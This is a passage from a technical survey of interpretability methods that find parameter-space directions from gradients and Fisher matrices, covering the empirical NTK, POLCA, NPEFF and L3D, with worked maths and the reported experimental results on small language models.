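The matrix $BB^\top$ compares examples, and $B^\top B$ compares parameters. The entry of $B^\top B$ for two parameters is large when their gradients are often large on the same examples and tend to have the same sign. For $n$ examples and $D$ parameters, $BB^\top$ is $n \times n$ and $B^\top B$ is $D \times D$, but the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

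To see why, suppose $u$ is an eigenvector of $BB^\top$ with eigenvalue $\mu > 0$, so that $BB^\top u = \mu u$. Multiplying both sides by $B^\top$ gives

$$B^\top B\,(B^\top u) = \mu\,(B^\top u).$$

The vector $B^\top u$ is therefore an eigenvector of $B^\top B$ with the same eigenvalue. If $u$ has length one, then

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}}\,B^\top u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}}\sum_i u_i\, g_i, \qquad u_i = \frac{g_i\cdot v}{\sqrt{\mu}},$$

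and $v$ also has length one. Each pattern $u$ across the examples corresponds to a parameter-space direction $v$. The direction is a weighted sum of the gradients, and each example's entry in $u$ measures how far its gradient points along $v$.

Using $BB^\top$ instead of $B^\top B$ also saves much computation. For 10,000 tokens and 19 million parameters, $BB^\top$ has 100 million entries, while $B^\top B$ has about 360 trillion.

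For the three gradients above,

$$BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.71\\ 0 & 1 & 0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $BB^\top$ are 2, 1 and 0, and those of $B^\top B$ are 2 and 1. The eigenvectors of $B^\top B$ are the parameter directions, $(0.71, 0.71)$ for eigenvalue 2 and $(0.71, -0.71)$ for eigenvalue 1. Together they describe all three gradients exactly, but neither matches $d_1$ or $d_2$, and the leading eigenvector mixes the two skills.

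A sparsity penalty can distinguish between these descriptions. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to about 3.4 with $d_1$ and $d_2$, and to about 3.8 with the eigenvectors, so sparse dictionary learning would select $d_1$ and $d_2$. This result depends on limiting the dictionary to two components. With three, each example could have its own component, which would lower the sum to 3, and the link between the examples would disappear again.

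### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used the eigenvectors themselves instead of clustering the examples. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) compares the gradients of a model's outputs. If $f_i(x)$ is the model's $i$-th output on input $x$, the kernel is

$$K_{ij}(x_1,x_2) = \nabla_\theta f_i(x_1)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_j(x_2).$$

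Like the margin gradient in the logistic regression example, the kernel measures sensitivity and does not shrink when the model becomes confident.

The kernel comes from a theory of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For these networks, one can use the kernel at the start of training to calculate what the network will learn. Most practical networks don't meet these conditions, so Lin treats the link between eigenvectors and learned features as a conjecture to test.

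For one output, each eigenvector $\psi$ of the kernel gives a number to every example in the dataset. It can also score a new input, using

$$F_\psi(x) = \sum_i \psi_i\,K(x_i,x) = \Big(\sum_i \psi_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\Big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The sum in brackets is the corresponding parameter-space direction, so the score measures how much a step along that direction would change the output.

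Earlier work had found recognisable patterns in these eigenvectors. In image models, *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports one eigenvector that seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another that seemed to capture horizontal edges. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020), a network learned to separate points inside a circle from those outside it, and the leading eigenvectors came to reflect the circular boundary during training.

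For a squared-error loss, the leading eigenvectors correspond to the directions with the highest Gauss-Newton curvature. Lin therefore starts with the directions that Arnoldi influence keeps but the influence formula weights least.

### Modular addition

Lin tested the kernel on a small network that learned to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 29. Researchers already knew how this type of network solves the task. Its first layer represents $a$ and $b$ as waves of different frequencies, known as Fourier features, and its second layer uses waves that depend on $a+b$ and $a-b$.

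The eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. There are 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so each block has room for two of the four sets of waves. Lin measured the overlap between each block and each set, for which a perfect score is 28:

| Block of eigenvectors | Overlap with waves in $a$ | Overlap with waves in $a+b$ | Overlap with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
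| 1–56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 57–112 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

Between about epochs 75 and 100, the network also showed grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after it had fitted the training data. The overlap between eigenvectors 57–112 and the waves in $a+b$ rose smoothly until about epoch 100, and rose fastest near epoch 75.

The other block overlapped with the waves in $a$ and $b$ before training began, so it is not evidence of learning. Only the later block shows a change that accompanied the new ability. Lin explains the early overlap from the structure of the task. At the start, the first layer's part of the kernel is zero unless two inputs share a value of $a$ or $b$, and is about equally large whichever value they share. Any kernel with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors.

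The result applies to each block as a whole, not to single eigenvectors, because the eigenvalues within a block are close together. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a post about an earlier version of the work, the eigenvectors matched individual waves only after a rotation based on the task's known symmetries. Researchers would not usually know the right rotation for a language model.

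Lin then trained a one-layer transformer on the same task. Such models use only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs. In the main run, the model used two. The top five eigenvectors for the output layer had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in $a+b$ at those frequencies. In four more runs, the corresponding overlap ranged from 55% to 99% of the maximum. It was lowest in the run where the model solved only 67% of unseen problems.

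For the output layer, however, the gradients provide no information beyond the activations. Lin's derivation shows that this layer's kernel consists of the dot products of the final activations, so its eigenvectors are those that principal component analysis (PCA) would find without subtracting the mean. The same is true of the layer that writes the multilayer perceptron's result, apart from a fixed rescaling. These results show that the activations contain the waves, but they don't show that gradients are a better way to find them.

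### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

The comparison with PCA is more informative in a deeper model, where the kernel also depends on how later layers use a layer's output. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from the children's story dataset and computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. The gradients covered only the output matrix of each layer's multilayer perceptron.

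Lin tried to recover grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. For each feature, Lin chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half, then did the same with 25 principal components of the activations at each layer. The scores below are AUCs, written as fractions instead of percentages.

| Feature | Kernel eigenvector | Activation PCA |
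|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, and its average advantage across all 14 was about 0.03. Lin repeated the experiment with three new samples of passages. Over all four samples, the kernel did better in 49 of 55 comparisons, so its advantage is small but fairly consistent.

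The choice of features may favour the kernel over PCA. The features describe the word that the model is about to predict, and the kernel gives more weight to activations that affect the prediction, while PCA treats all variation in the activations alike. Lin did not compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, arguing that the dataset was too small to train one. The results are also correlational, because Lin did not change the weights along any of the directions to see whether the model's grammar changed.

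### Grouping examples separately along each direction

Another way to handle polygenic examples is to cluster them several times, once for each direction. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this with a method called POLCA. They compute the leading eigenvector of the Hessian at intervals during training, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, they estimate how much the loss changed because the weights moved along $b$:

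$$\Delta_b L(x) \approx \big(b\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

with a small correction for curvature. Adding these changes over time gives every token one loss curve per direction. They then group tokens whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes.

Suppose training moves the weights by $-0.1$ along $d_1$, and later by $-0.1$ along $d_2$. The loss on the example with gradient $(0.71, 0.71)$ falls by 0.071 each time, so its total loss drops twice, while the total loss on each of the other two examples drops only once. If we split the loss changes by direction, this example's loss along $d_1$ drops once, at the same time as that of the example with gradient $(1,0)$, and its loss along $d_2$ drops at the same time as that of the other example. It can therefore join both groups.

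Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They looked for the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. When they clustered tokens by their total loss, at most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best cluster involved a carry, and that cluster contained 74% of all such tokens.

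Part of the improvement comes from having more clusters to choose from, since POLCA regroups the tokens for each of up to 50 directions. Random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries. The Hessian's eigenvectors mattered more for finding sudden changes late in training, after the total loss had levelled off. About 36% of their clusters showed such a change, compared with 3% for random directions.

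They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They assigned the final labels by hand, after an automatic step that looked only for parts of speech.

Unlike QDG and the kernel, POLCA uses the actual movement of the weights, so it can show that a change along a direction lowered the loss on a token. But the tokens came from a validation set, and the method does not identify the training examples that caused the movement. The description is also not very sparse, since along the average direction in the arithmetic model, the loss fell for about half the tokens and rose for the rest. Kangaslahti and colleagues also warn that a Hessian eigenvector may combine many concepts, and suggest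 that non-orthogonal directions might separate them more cleanly.

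## NPEFF: factorising each example's Fisher matrix

Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization (NPEFF) learns parameter-space directions that need not be at right angles, and it can link several of them to one example. This makes it better suited to polygenic behaviour than gradient clustering, which has to put each example in a single group. Matena and Raffel introduced the method in *NPEFF* (2023) and tested it on older text and image models. In the revised version, *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2026), they changed how they compress the data and applied the method to newer language models.

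### The per-example Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix for a dataset is an average over its inputs. Matena and Raffel skip that average and keep a separate matrix for each input $x$:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x,\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x,\theta)^\top,$$

where $y$ runs over the answers the model could give. As with the matrix for a whole dataset, a small parameter change $\delta$ shifts the model's predictions on $x$ by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$.

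The matrix therefore covers every answer, whereas the gradient of a loss covers only one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and each answer has one parameter that sets its score. The gradient of the top answer's log-probability is $(0.5, -0.25, -0.25)$. A step of $(0, 0.2, -0.2)$ is at right angles to this gradient, so it barely changes the top answer's probability, but it moves the other two to about 0.30 and 0.20. The Fisher matrix captures this change, giving a KL divergence of 0.01.

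Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, writes the same matrix as

$$F(x) = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $J$ contains the derivatives of the answers' scores with respect to the parameters. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with $C$ answers the matrix has a rank of at most $C-1$. With two answers it has a rank of one:

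$$F(x) = p_1 p_2\, d\,d^\top,$$

where $d$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The gradient of either answer's log-probability also lies along $d$. For a task with two answers, a single gradient therefore gives the same direction as the Fisher matrix.

An example's Fisher matrix depends on the model's predictions but not on the true label. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive. The loss gradient is $-0.1\,d$ if the label is "positive" and $0.9\,d$ if it is "negative", so training with the negative label would push the parameters the opposite way and nine times as hard. The Fisher matrix is $0.09\,d\,d^\top$ in both cases. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters, so NPEFF can't show which training examples moved the parameters along a component, or in which direction.

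Using the labels would give the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) notes that a training label is not a sample from the model's predictions, and finds that using labels in place of samples can distort training updates so much that they become worse than plain gradient descent. The empirical Fisher would also not fully solve the attribution problem, because a gradient $g$ and its opposite $-g$ give the same matrix $g\,g^\top$.

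### Compressing the matrices

For a model with 360 million parameters, one Fisher matrix has more than $10^{17}$ entries, so Matena and Raffel never write it out. They store a matrix $Q$ whose rows are $\sqrt{p(y \mid x,\theta)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x,\theta)$, one for each answer $y$, so that $F(x) = Q^\top Q$.

Computing $Q$ takes one backward pass per answer, which is too slow when the answer could be any token in the vocabulary. For tasks with many answers, they combine the rows at random. Let $M$ be a random matrix with far fewer rows than there are answers, chosen so that $M^\top M$ is close to the identity. Then

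$$(MQ)^\top(MQ) = Q^\top M^\top M\,Q \approx Q^\top Q.$$

Each backward pass produces one row of $MQ$, which mixes the gradients of all the answers. Keeping only the directions that account for most of the matrix then reduces the number of rows further.

Each row still has one entry per parameter, so NPEFF also shortens the rows with a random projection. The projection matrix $\Pi$ contains mostly zeros and some 1s and $-1$s, and each parameter contributes to about 32 of the projected entries. The software regenerates $\Pi$ from a random seed when needed instead of storing it. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, and NPEFF's updates depend on the vectors only through their dot products. If the projection preserved dot products exactly, the algorithm would give the same coefficients as on the full vectors.

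Finally, they scale each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1, so its squared entries add up to 1. In the first version, Matena and Raffel found that leaving out this step produced components that fitted outliers. The scaling also removes information about how sensitive the model is to each example overall.

### The factorisation

NPEFF approximates each scaled matrix $F_i$ by a sum of rank-one matrices that all the examples share. It minimises

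$$\sum_i \Big\| F_i - \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_{ij}\, h_j h_j^\top \Big\|_F^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad c_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Each $h_j$ is a pseudo-Fisher vector, the component's direction in parameter space, and $c_{ij}$ measures how strongly example $i$ involves it. If $\alpha_i$ is the norm of the matrix before scaling, the KL formula becomes

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha_i}{2}\sum_j c_{ij}\,(h_j\cdot\delta)^2.$$

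Every term is zero or positive, so the effects of two components cannot cancel. Replacing $h_j$ with $-h_j$ leaves the terms unchanged, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. Unlike standard sparse dictionary learning, the objective has no sparsity penalty. Any sparsity in the coefficients comes from requiring them to be nonnegative.

This form limits how well NPEFF can describe tasks with two answers. Each Fisher matrix then has a rank of one, and a sum of positive multiples of $h_j h_j^\top$ has a rank of one only if all the directions in it are parallel. Take the earlier polygenic example, whose gradient was $(0.71, 0.71)$. Two components along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reproduce the gradient exactly, but they reproduce only half of its Fisher matrix, measured by squared entries:

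$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\approx\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

NPEFF can therefore assign several components to a two-answer example only with some reconstruction error. With 512 components, Matena and Raffel measured an error of 0.40 on new film reviews, where 1 would mean reproducing nothing. A high error means that the components leave out much of what the matrix contains, though not necessarily that they are wrong.

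The algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients and the directions. It multiplies each coefficient by a ratio:

$$c_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; c_{ij}\;\frac{h_j^\top F_i\, h_j}{\sum_l c_{il}\,(h_l\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how far the example's matrix extends along $h_j$, and the denominator measures the same for the current approximation. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the coefficient doubles. Because the ratio is never negative, the coefficients can't become negative. The algorithm then adjusts the directions with an ordinary gradient descent step.

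A coefficient that reaches zero stays there because each update multiplies its current value. Poor initial directions can send all the coefficients to zero. To prevent this, Matena and Raffel updated only the directions for the first 1,000 steps, then updated both the directions and the coefficients for 3,000 more. They have no proof that the procedure converges, but the loss never rose in their experiments.

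### Recovering directions by compressed sensing

The algorithm returns each direction as a short, compressed vector $b$. Changing the model's weights requires the full vector $v$, which has one entry per parameter. Many full vectors project to the same $b$, so researchers need a rule for choosing one.

Compressed sensing chooses a vector with few large entries. Matena and Raffel minimise

$$\|v\|_1 + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,\|\Pi v - b\|^2,$$

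where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\mu$ sets how closely the projection must match. The calculation usually takes a few seconds at most.

This step assumes that each direction involves relatively few weights, which is separate from assuming that each example involves few directions. In the first version, Matena and Raffel observed that most entries in the per-example Fisher matrices of trained networks were very small, which offers some support for the assumption about weights. But the procedure would poorly recover a component spread evenly across the weights. They also ran only one inner iteration of the solver because this worked best in their perturbation experiments. That is a good reason to use the recovered vectors to change the model, but not to interpret their individual entries as showing where a skill is stored.

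### Components in SmolLM2-360M

The main experiments used SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, and prompts from four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Possible answers | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 2 | 512 |
| Yahoo Answers Topics | Identify the topic of a question | 10 | 2,048 |
| CLINC150 | Identify the intent behind a request | 151 | 512 |
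| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Any token | 2,048 |

To interpret a component, Matena and Raffel looked at the examples with the highest coefficients. The top examples for one Yahoo component were questions about losing weight quickly, and those for one TriviaQA component were questions about the year someone died.

They tested these impressions on 50 components from each of the Yahoo and TriviaQA datasets. Two people looked at each component's top five examples, mixed in with groups of five random examples, and judged whether each group had a common theme. The judges saw at least a possible theme in 78% of the Yahoo components and 90% of the TriviaQA components, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. Google's Gemini 3 Thinking model found themes in 96% of the Yahoo components, 88% of the TriviaQA components and none of the random groups.

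A recognisable theme does not fully describe what a component responds to. One SST2 component seemed to represent praise for an actor or director. Its average coefficient on its top 128 reviews was 0.192, which fell to 0.014 when a language model rewrote the reviews to be negative and to 0.094 when the model removed people's names. But several newly written reviews that praised actors and directors by name or role had a coefficient of zero.

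A Yahoo component for questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" was similarly specific. Replacing "favorite" with "least favorite" reduced the average coefficient only from 0.259 to 0.196, while replacing it with "preferred" reduced it to 0.109. Reversing the meaning had less effect than using a synonym, which makes sense when the task is to classify questions by topic. The coefficient was zero for "What is your favorite song?" because other components covered questions that did not name a band or other specific subject.

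### Comparison with clustering, autoencoders and SVD

Matena and Raffel compared NPEFF with G-NPEFF, a version that takes less compute and replaces each Fisher matrix with the gradient of the predicted answer's log-probability. They also compared it with four other approaches. One clusters gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did. Another uses a sparse autoencoder for the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, with 32 features per example. The other two apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to gradients or activations, to find perpendicular directions that account for as much of the data as possible.

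They counted a component as prediction-tuned if the model gave the same answer to all of its top 16 examples. They also counted label-only components, whose top examples shared a true label but not a prediction. A factor that influences a polygenic prediction will sometimes be outweighed by others, so they treat label-only components as the clearest sign that a method has found such factors. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of label-only components, then the percentage of prediction-tuned components. TriviaQA has no fixed set of labels, so its cells give only the prediction-tuned percentage.

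| Method | SST2 | Yahoo | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 15.0 / 69.1 | 1.9 / 35.7 | 20.5 / 22.9 | 27.4 |
| G-NPEFF | 14.6 / 69.5 | 0.3 / 94.7 | 1.8 / 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 96.9 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.0 / 10.2 | 1.0 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 3.5 | 2.1 |
| SVD of gradients | 1.4 / 19.9 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.2 / 9.4 | 5.6 |
| SVD of activations | 0.4 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.2 |

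NPEFF had the most label-only components on all three labelled datasets. Gradient clustering had none, and almost all of its groups matched the model's predictions. The autoencoder had few components of either kind, which Matena and Raffel attribute to activations containing a lot of information irrelevant to the answer. NPEFF also had the most label-only components in SmolLM2-1.7B and GPT-2 Medium.

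The evidence is much weaker for the Yahoo dataset, where only 1.9% of NPEFF's components were label-only. The measure also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model always gave the right label, a component's examples could not share a label without also sharing a prediction. SmolLM2-360M classified only 63.8% of the SST2 reviews correctly, so many label-only components were possible. The percentage therefore doesn't estimate how much of the model's behaviour is polygenic, but it is still useful for comparing methods on the same dataset, since they all describe the same model and the same mistakes.

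The NPEFF paper leaves influence functions and other attribution methods out of its comparison. It argues that these methods explain a behaviour by listing influential training examples and so cannot find factors that many examples share. A single influence score cannot find such factors, but Wang, Adebayo and colleagues had already used influence embeddings to find groups of related errors. A comparison with that method could have tested whether the Fisher matrices reveal groups that influence embeddings miss.

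### Changing the model along a component

If a component is important for its top examples, changing the weights along it should affect those examples more than others. Matena and Raffel tested this using 128 components from each dataset (32 for CLINC150). They first removed each direction's overlap with the other components, except those whose cosine similarity to it was 0.5 or more. They then moved the weights a distance of 20 along the resulting direction and measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence. The table gives the average change for a component's top 16 examples divided by the average for random examples. They tried both signs of each direction and reported the larger ratio.

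| Method | SST2 | Yahoo | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The top examples were not just easier to disrupt, since their Fisher matrices were on average 5% to 18% smaller than those of random examples for the NPEFF components, and a change in an arbitrary direction would probably have affected them slightly less. G-NPEFF did slightly better than NPEFF, which Matena and Raffel attribute to its focus on the predicted answer. Factors that determine the top answer are more likely to dominate the model's behaviour, so disrupting them has a larger effect.

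The factorisation partly guarantees this result because it looks for directions along which many examples' Fisher matrices are large. The experiment adds evidence that the directions survive compression and recovery, and that the KL formula remains useful for a sizeable change to the weights. The experiment shows that a direction matters for a group of predictions, but not that the model uses the same algorithm for all of them. Matena and Raffel acknowledge this and suggest tracing the model's circuits to find the algorithms.

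The first version tested NPEFF on a model whose concepts were known in advance. Matena and Raffel built the model with TRACR, which converts a written program into a transformer, to decide whether one simple statement followed from another. When they used 32 components, 30 had top examples that all involved at least one concept from the program, and when they used 128, 92 did. This is good evidence that NPEFF can find concepts a model uses, although a compiled program may be easier to decompose than a model that learned from data.

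They also tried to correct mistakes in a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implied another, using the components. They selected 48 components for which at least half of the top 16 predictions were wrong, and changed the weights along each one. Only four changes raised the model's accuracy by 0.5% or more. Disrupting a component is therefore much easier than repairing it, as one might expect, since the Fisher matrix contains no information about the correct answer.

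### In-context learning

In-context learning also lets a model perform a new task using examples in its prompt. Adding six labelled reviews to the prompt raised SmolLM2-360M's accuracy on SST2 from 63.8% to 91.6%. Matena and Raffel asked whether the model had learned something new from these reviews or had only made better use of abilities it already had.

They took the components from the model without the six reviews and assigned each one a sentiment if at least 75% of its top 16 examples had that label. To classify a review, they added up its coefficients for the positive and negative components and chose the larger total. This classifier was 88.7% accurate and agreed with the six-example model on 89.0% of reviews. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed on about 82%. Clusters of gradients gave an accuracy of 84.8%, and SVD of gradients gave 65.3%.

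Matena and Raffel conclude that most of the improvement came from adapting to how the task was presented. The experiment shows that the original model was already sensitive to differences between positive and negative reviews. But the classifier used the true labels of up to 16 reviews for each of 512 components, far more than the six reviews in the prompt. Matena and Raffel also did not measure how those six reviews changed the components' coefficients, so the result does not establish that in-context learning works by reweighting existing components.

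### Stability

Changing the size of the random projection made little difference. On SST2, the share of prediction-tuned components was 65.4% with 128 projected entries, 69.1% with 1,024 and 70.9% with 65,536.

The number of components mattered more. On new CLINC150 examples, increasing it from 32 to 2,048 reduced the reconstruction error from 0.63 to 0.39, and the share of label-only components peaked at 512 components. As the number increased, components for general behaviours tended to split into more specific ones. No single list of components is correct, so researchers have to choose how much detail they want.

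The random starting point also affected individual components. Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF with five seeds and matched the components between runs. With 512 components on SST2, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, but their coefficients across the examples had a similarity of only 0.61. On CLINC150, the coefficient similarity was 0.81. The overall percentages of tuned components hardly changed, so conclusions about the method are more reliable than conclusions about one component on SST2, especially when those depend on which examples have the highest coefficients.

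For tasks with many answers, the NPEFF paper also tests sampling answers from the model instead of combining all of them at random. On CLINC150, sampling reduced the share of label-only components from 20.5% to 11.3%. Sampling often misses the correct answer when the model gives it a low probability, and so loses the factors that support that answer.

### When gradients are enough

G-NPEFF works almost as well as NPEFF on SST2 because, with only two possible answers, the gradient and the Fisher matrix contain the same direction. But on Yahoo, which has ten possible answers, 94.7% of G-NPEFF's components were prediction-tuned, compared with 35.7% of NPEFF's. Matena and Raffel recommend G-NPEFF when there are few possible answers, when the model is nearly certain of most of its predictions, or when researchers care only about the answer the model chooses.

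The number of competing answers is a better guide than the model's certainty to how well one direction approximates the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Sun proves that the error from keeping only one direction approaches zero as the model becomes certain. But the matrix also approaches zero, and NPEFF scales every matrix back to the same size, so the error relative to the matrix's size is what matters. In the earlier example with three parameters, keeping one direction leaves out 55% of the matrix's norm when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and still leaves out 32% when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the remaining 2% all went to one other answer, a single direction would be exact.

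G-NPEFF also saves the least time on the tasks where it loses the least information. On one A6000 GPU, computing a Fisher matrix took 0.49 seconds per SST2 example, and computing a gradient took 0.39 seconds. For each Yahoo question, the Fisher matrix took 3.5 seconds and the gradient took 0.40 seconds. Computing the matrices took longer than factorising them. At 2.3 seconds per TriviaQA question, computing them for 40,000 questions would take about 26 hours. This work is easy to divide between GPUs, but would still require a lot of computation for a much larger model.

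## Local Loss Landscape Decomposition and methods that split the weights

NPEFF needs a matrix for each example because a single gradient covers only one answer. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) uses one gradient at a time, computed by comparing the example's output with a new reference each time. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses these gradients to learn parameter directions, called subnetworks, so that only a few are needed to describe each gradient.

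Other researchers split the trained weights themselves into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few parts to process any one input.

### The divergence gradient

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the model's output on an example $x$, and let $y_r$ be a reference output. L3D decomposes the gradient

$$g_{x,r} = \nabla_\theta D\big(f(x,\theta),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{\theta=\hat\theta},$$

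where $D$ measures the difference, or divergence, between the two outputs. Chrisman and colleagues use squared error for toy models and KL divergence for models that output probabilities. The reference stays fixed, so the gradient shows how a change in the parameters would move the output on $x$ toward or away from it.

The reference matters because an example that the model fits well has almost no training-loss gradient, as in the earlier case of logistic regression. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and let $y$ be the correct label. For squared error, the two gradients are

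$$\nabla_\theta L = 2J_x^\top\big(f(x)-y\big), \qquad g_{x,r} = 2J_x^\top\big(f(x)-y_r\big).$$

Suppose the model outputs 0.98, the label is 1 and the reference output is 0.2. The training-loss gradient is $-0.04\,J_x^\top$, and the divergence gradient is $1.56\,J_x^\top$, which is 39 times as long.

The formula also shows how L3D differs from NPEFF. Averaging $g_{x,r}\,g_{x,r}^\top$ over many references gives a matrix of the form $J_x^\top C J_x$, where $C$ depends on how far the output on $x$ is from the outputs on other examples. The Fisher matrix used by NPEFF has the same form, but its middle term depends on the model's uncertainty about $x$. When the model is nearly certain, the Fisher matrix is small, but the divergence gradient can still be large.

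Chrisman and colleagues considered three kinds of reference output. A uniform output does not reflect what the model usually produces, so using it favours components that affect unusually high or low outputs. An average output may hide correlations and be unlike any real output. They chose the model's output on another random example, which is realistic but makes the gradients noisier. All three gave reasonable results in early tests, but Chrisman and colleagues did not compare them rigorously.

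### How L3D learns its components

L3D learns two matrices. $V_{\text{in}}$ converts a gradient into one coefficient per component, and $V_{\text{out}}$ converts the coefficients back into a gradient. The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the components. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pair each example in a batch with a random reference and compute the divergence gradient $g$.
2. Compute the coefficients $c = V_{\text{in}}\,g$.
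3. Keep the largest coefficients in the whole batch, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero. This is batch top-k selection.
4. Compute the reconstruction $\hat g = V_{\text{out}}\,c$ from the coefficients that remain.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the normalised loss $\|g-\hat g\|\,/\,\|g\|$, then rescale each component to length one.

Chrisman and colleagues kept 10% of the coefficients in every experiment. With 32 examples and 10 components, for instance, L3D keeps 32 of the 320 coefficients. That averages one per example, but one example may use three components and another none.

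The loss compares lengths, so if the missing part is perpendicular to the reconstruction, an error of 40% means the components leave out 16% of the gradient's squared length.

A full component would have as many entries as the model has parameters. To save memory, L3D uses a Tucker decomposition, which builds each component's part of a weight matrix from smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-one component takes about 2,000 numbers instead of a million. L3D therefore assumes each component involves few input and output patterns, whereas NPEFF's recovery step assumes it involves few individual weights.

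### Tests on toy models

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on small networks with a known structure. In all of them, only a few inputs were active at a time.

| Task | Components | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 inputs using 2 hidden units | 5, rank 1 | 19% |
| Compute weighted sums of 10 inputs using 5 hidden units | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% |
| Square each of 5 inputs using 4 hidden layers | 5, rank 2 | 32% |

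The first network is a standard toy model of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. L3D found one component for each feature, and the components' directions were nearly parallel to the network's own. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference when several features are active at once. They expect less interference in larger networks, which have room for more directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

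The next network tests circuit superposition, where different computations share weights. It was trained to calculate each output from the inputs using coefficients chosen at random between 0 and 3. L3D again found one component per input. Multiplying the weights along each component's path through the network recovered the original coefficients up to scale, with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

Another test of L3D used a network trained on 30 inputs arranged in six groups of five, with all the inputs in a group active or inactive together. Of L3D's eight components, six matched the groups and two went unused. Without spare components, training often got stuck at a poor solution. A computation on five separate inputs should have a rank of five, but rank-one components reconstructed the gradients nearly as well. A good fit with low-rank components is therefore weak evidence that the underlying computation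 has a low rank.

For the squaring network, L3D found one component per input, but the error was high. Chrisman and colleagues think top-k selection caused much of it. With five components and only the top 10% of coefficients kept, L3D can use just half a component per example on average. The superposition test had the same limit but a lower error, so this is probably not the full explanation. Using up to 15 components reduced the error, and each active component still matched a single input.

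### Moving the weights along a component

To test whether a component affects only the relevant examples, Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights a distance $\delta$ along it and recomputed the outputs:

$$f(x,\,\hat\theta+\delta v_k).$$

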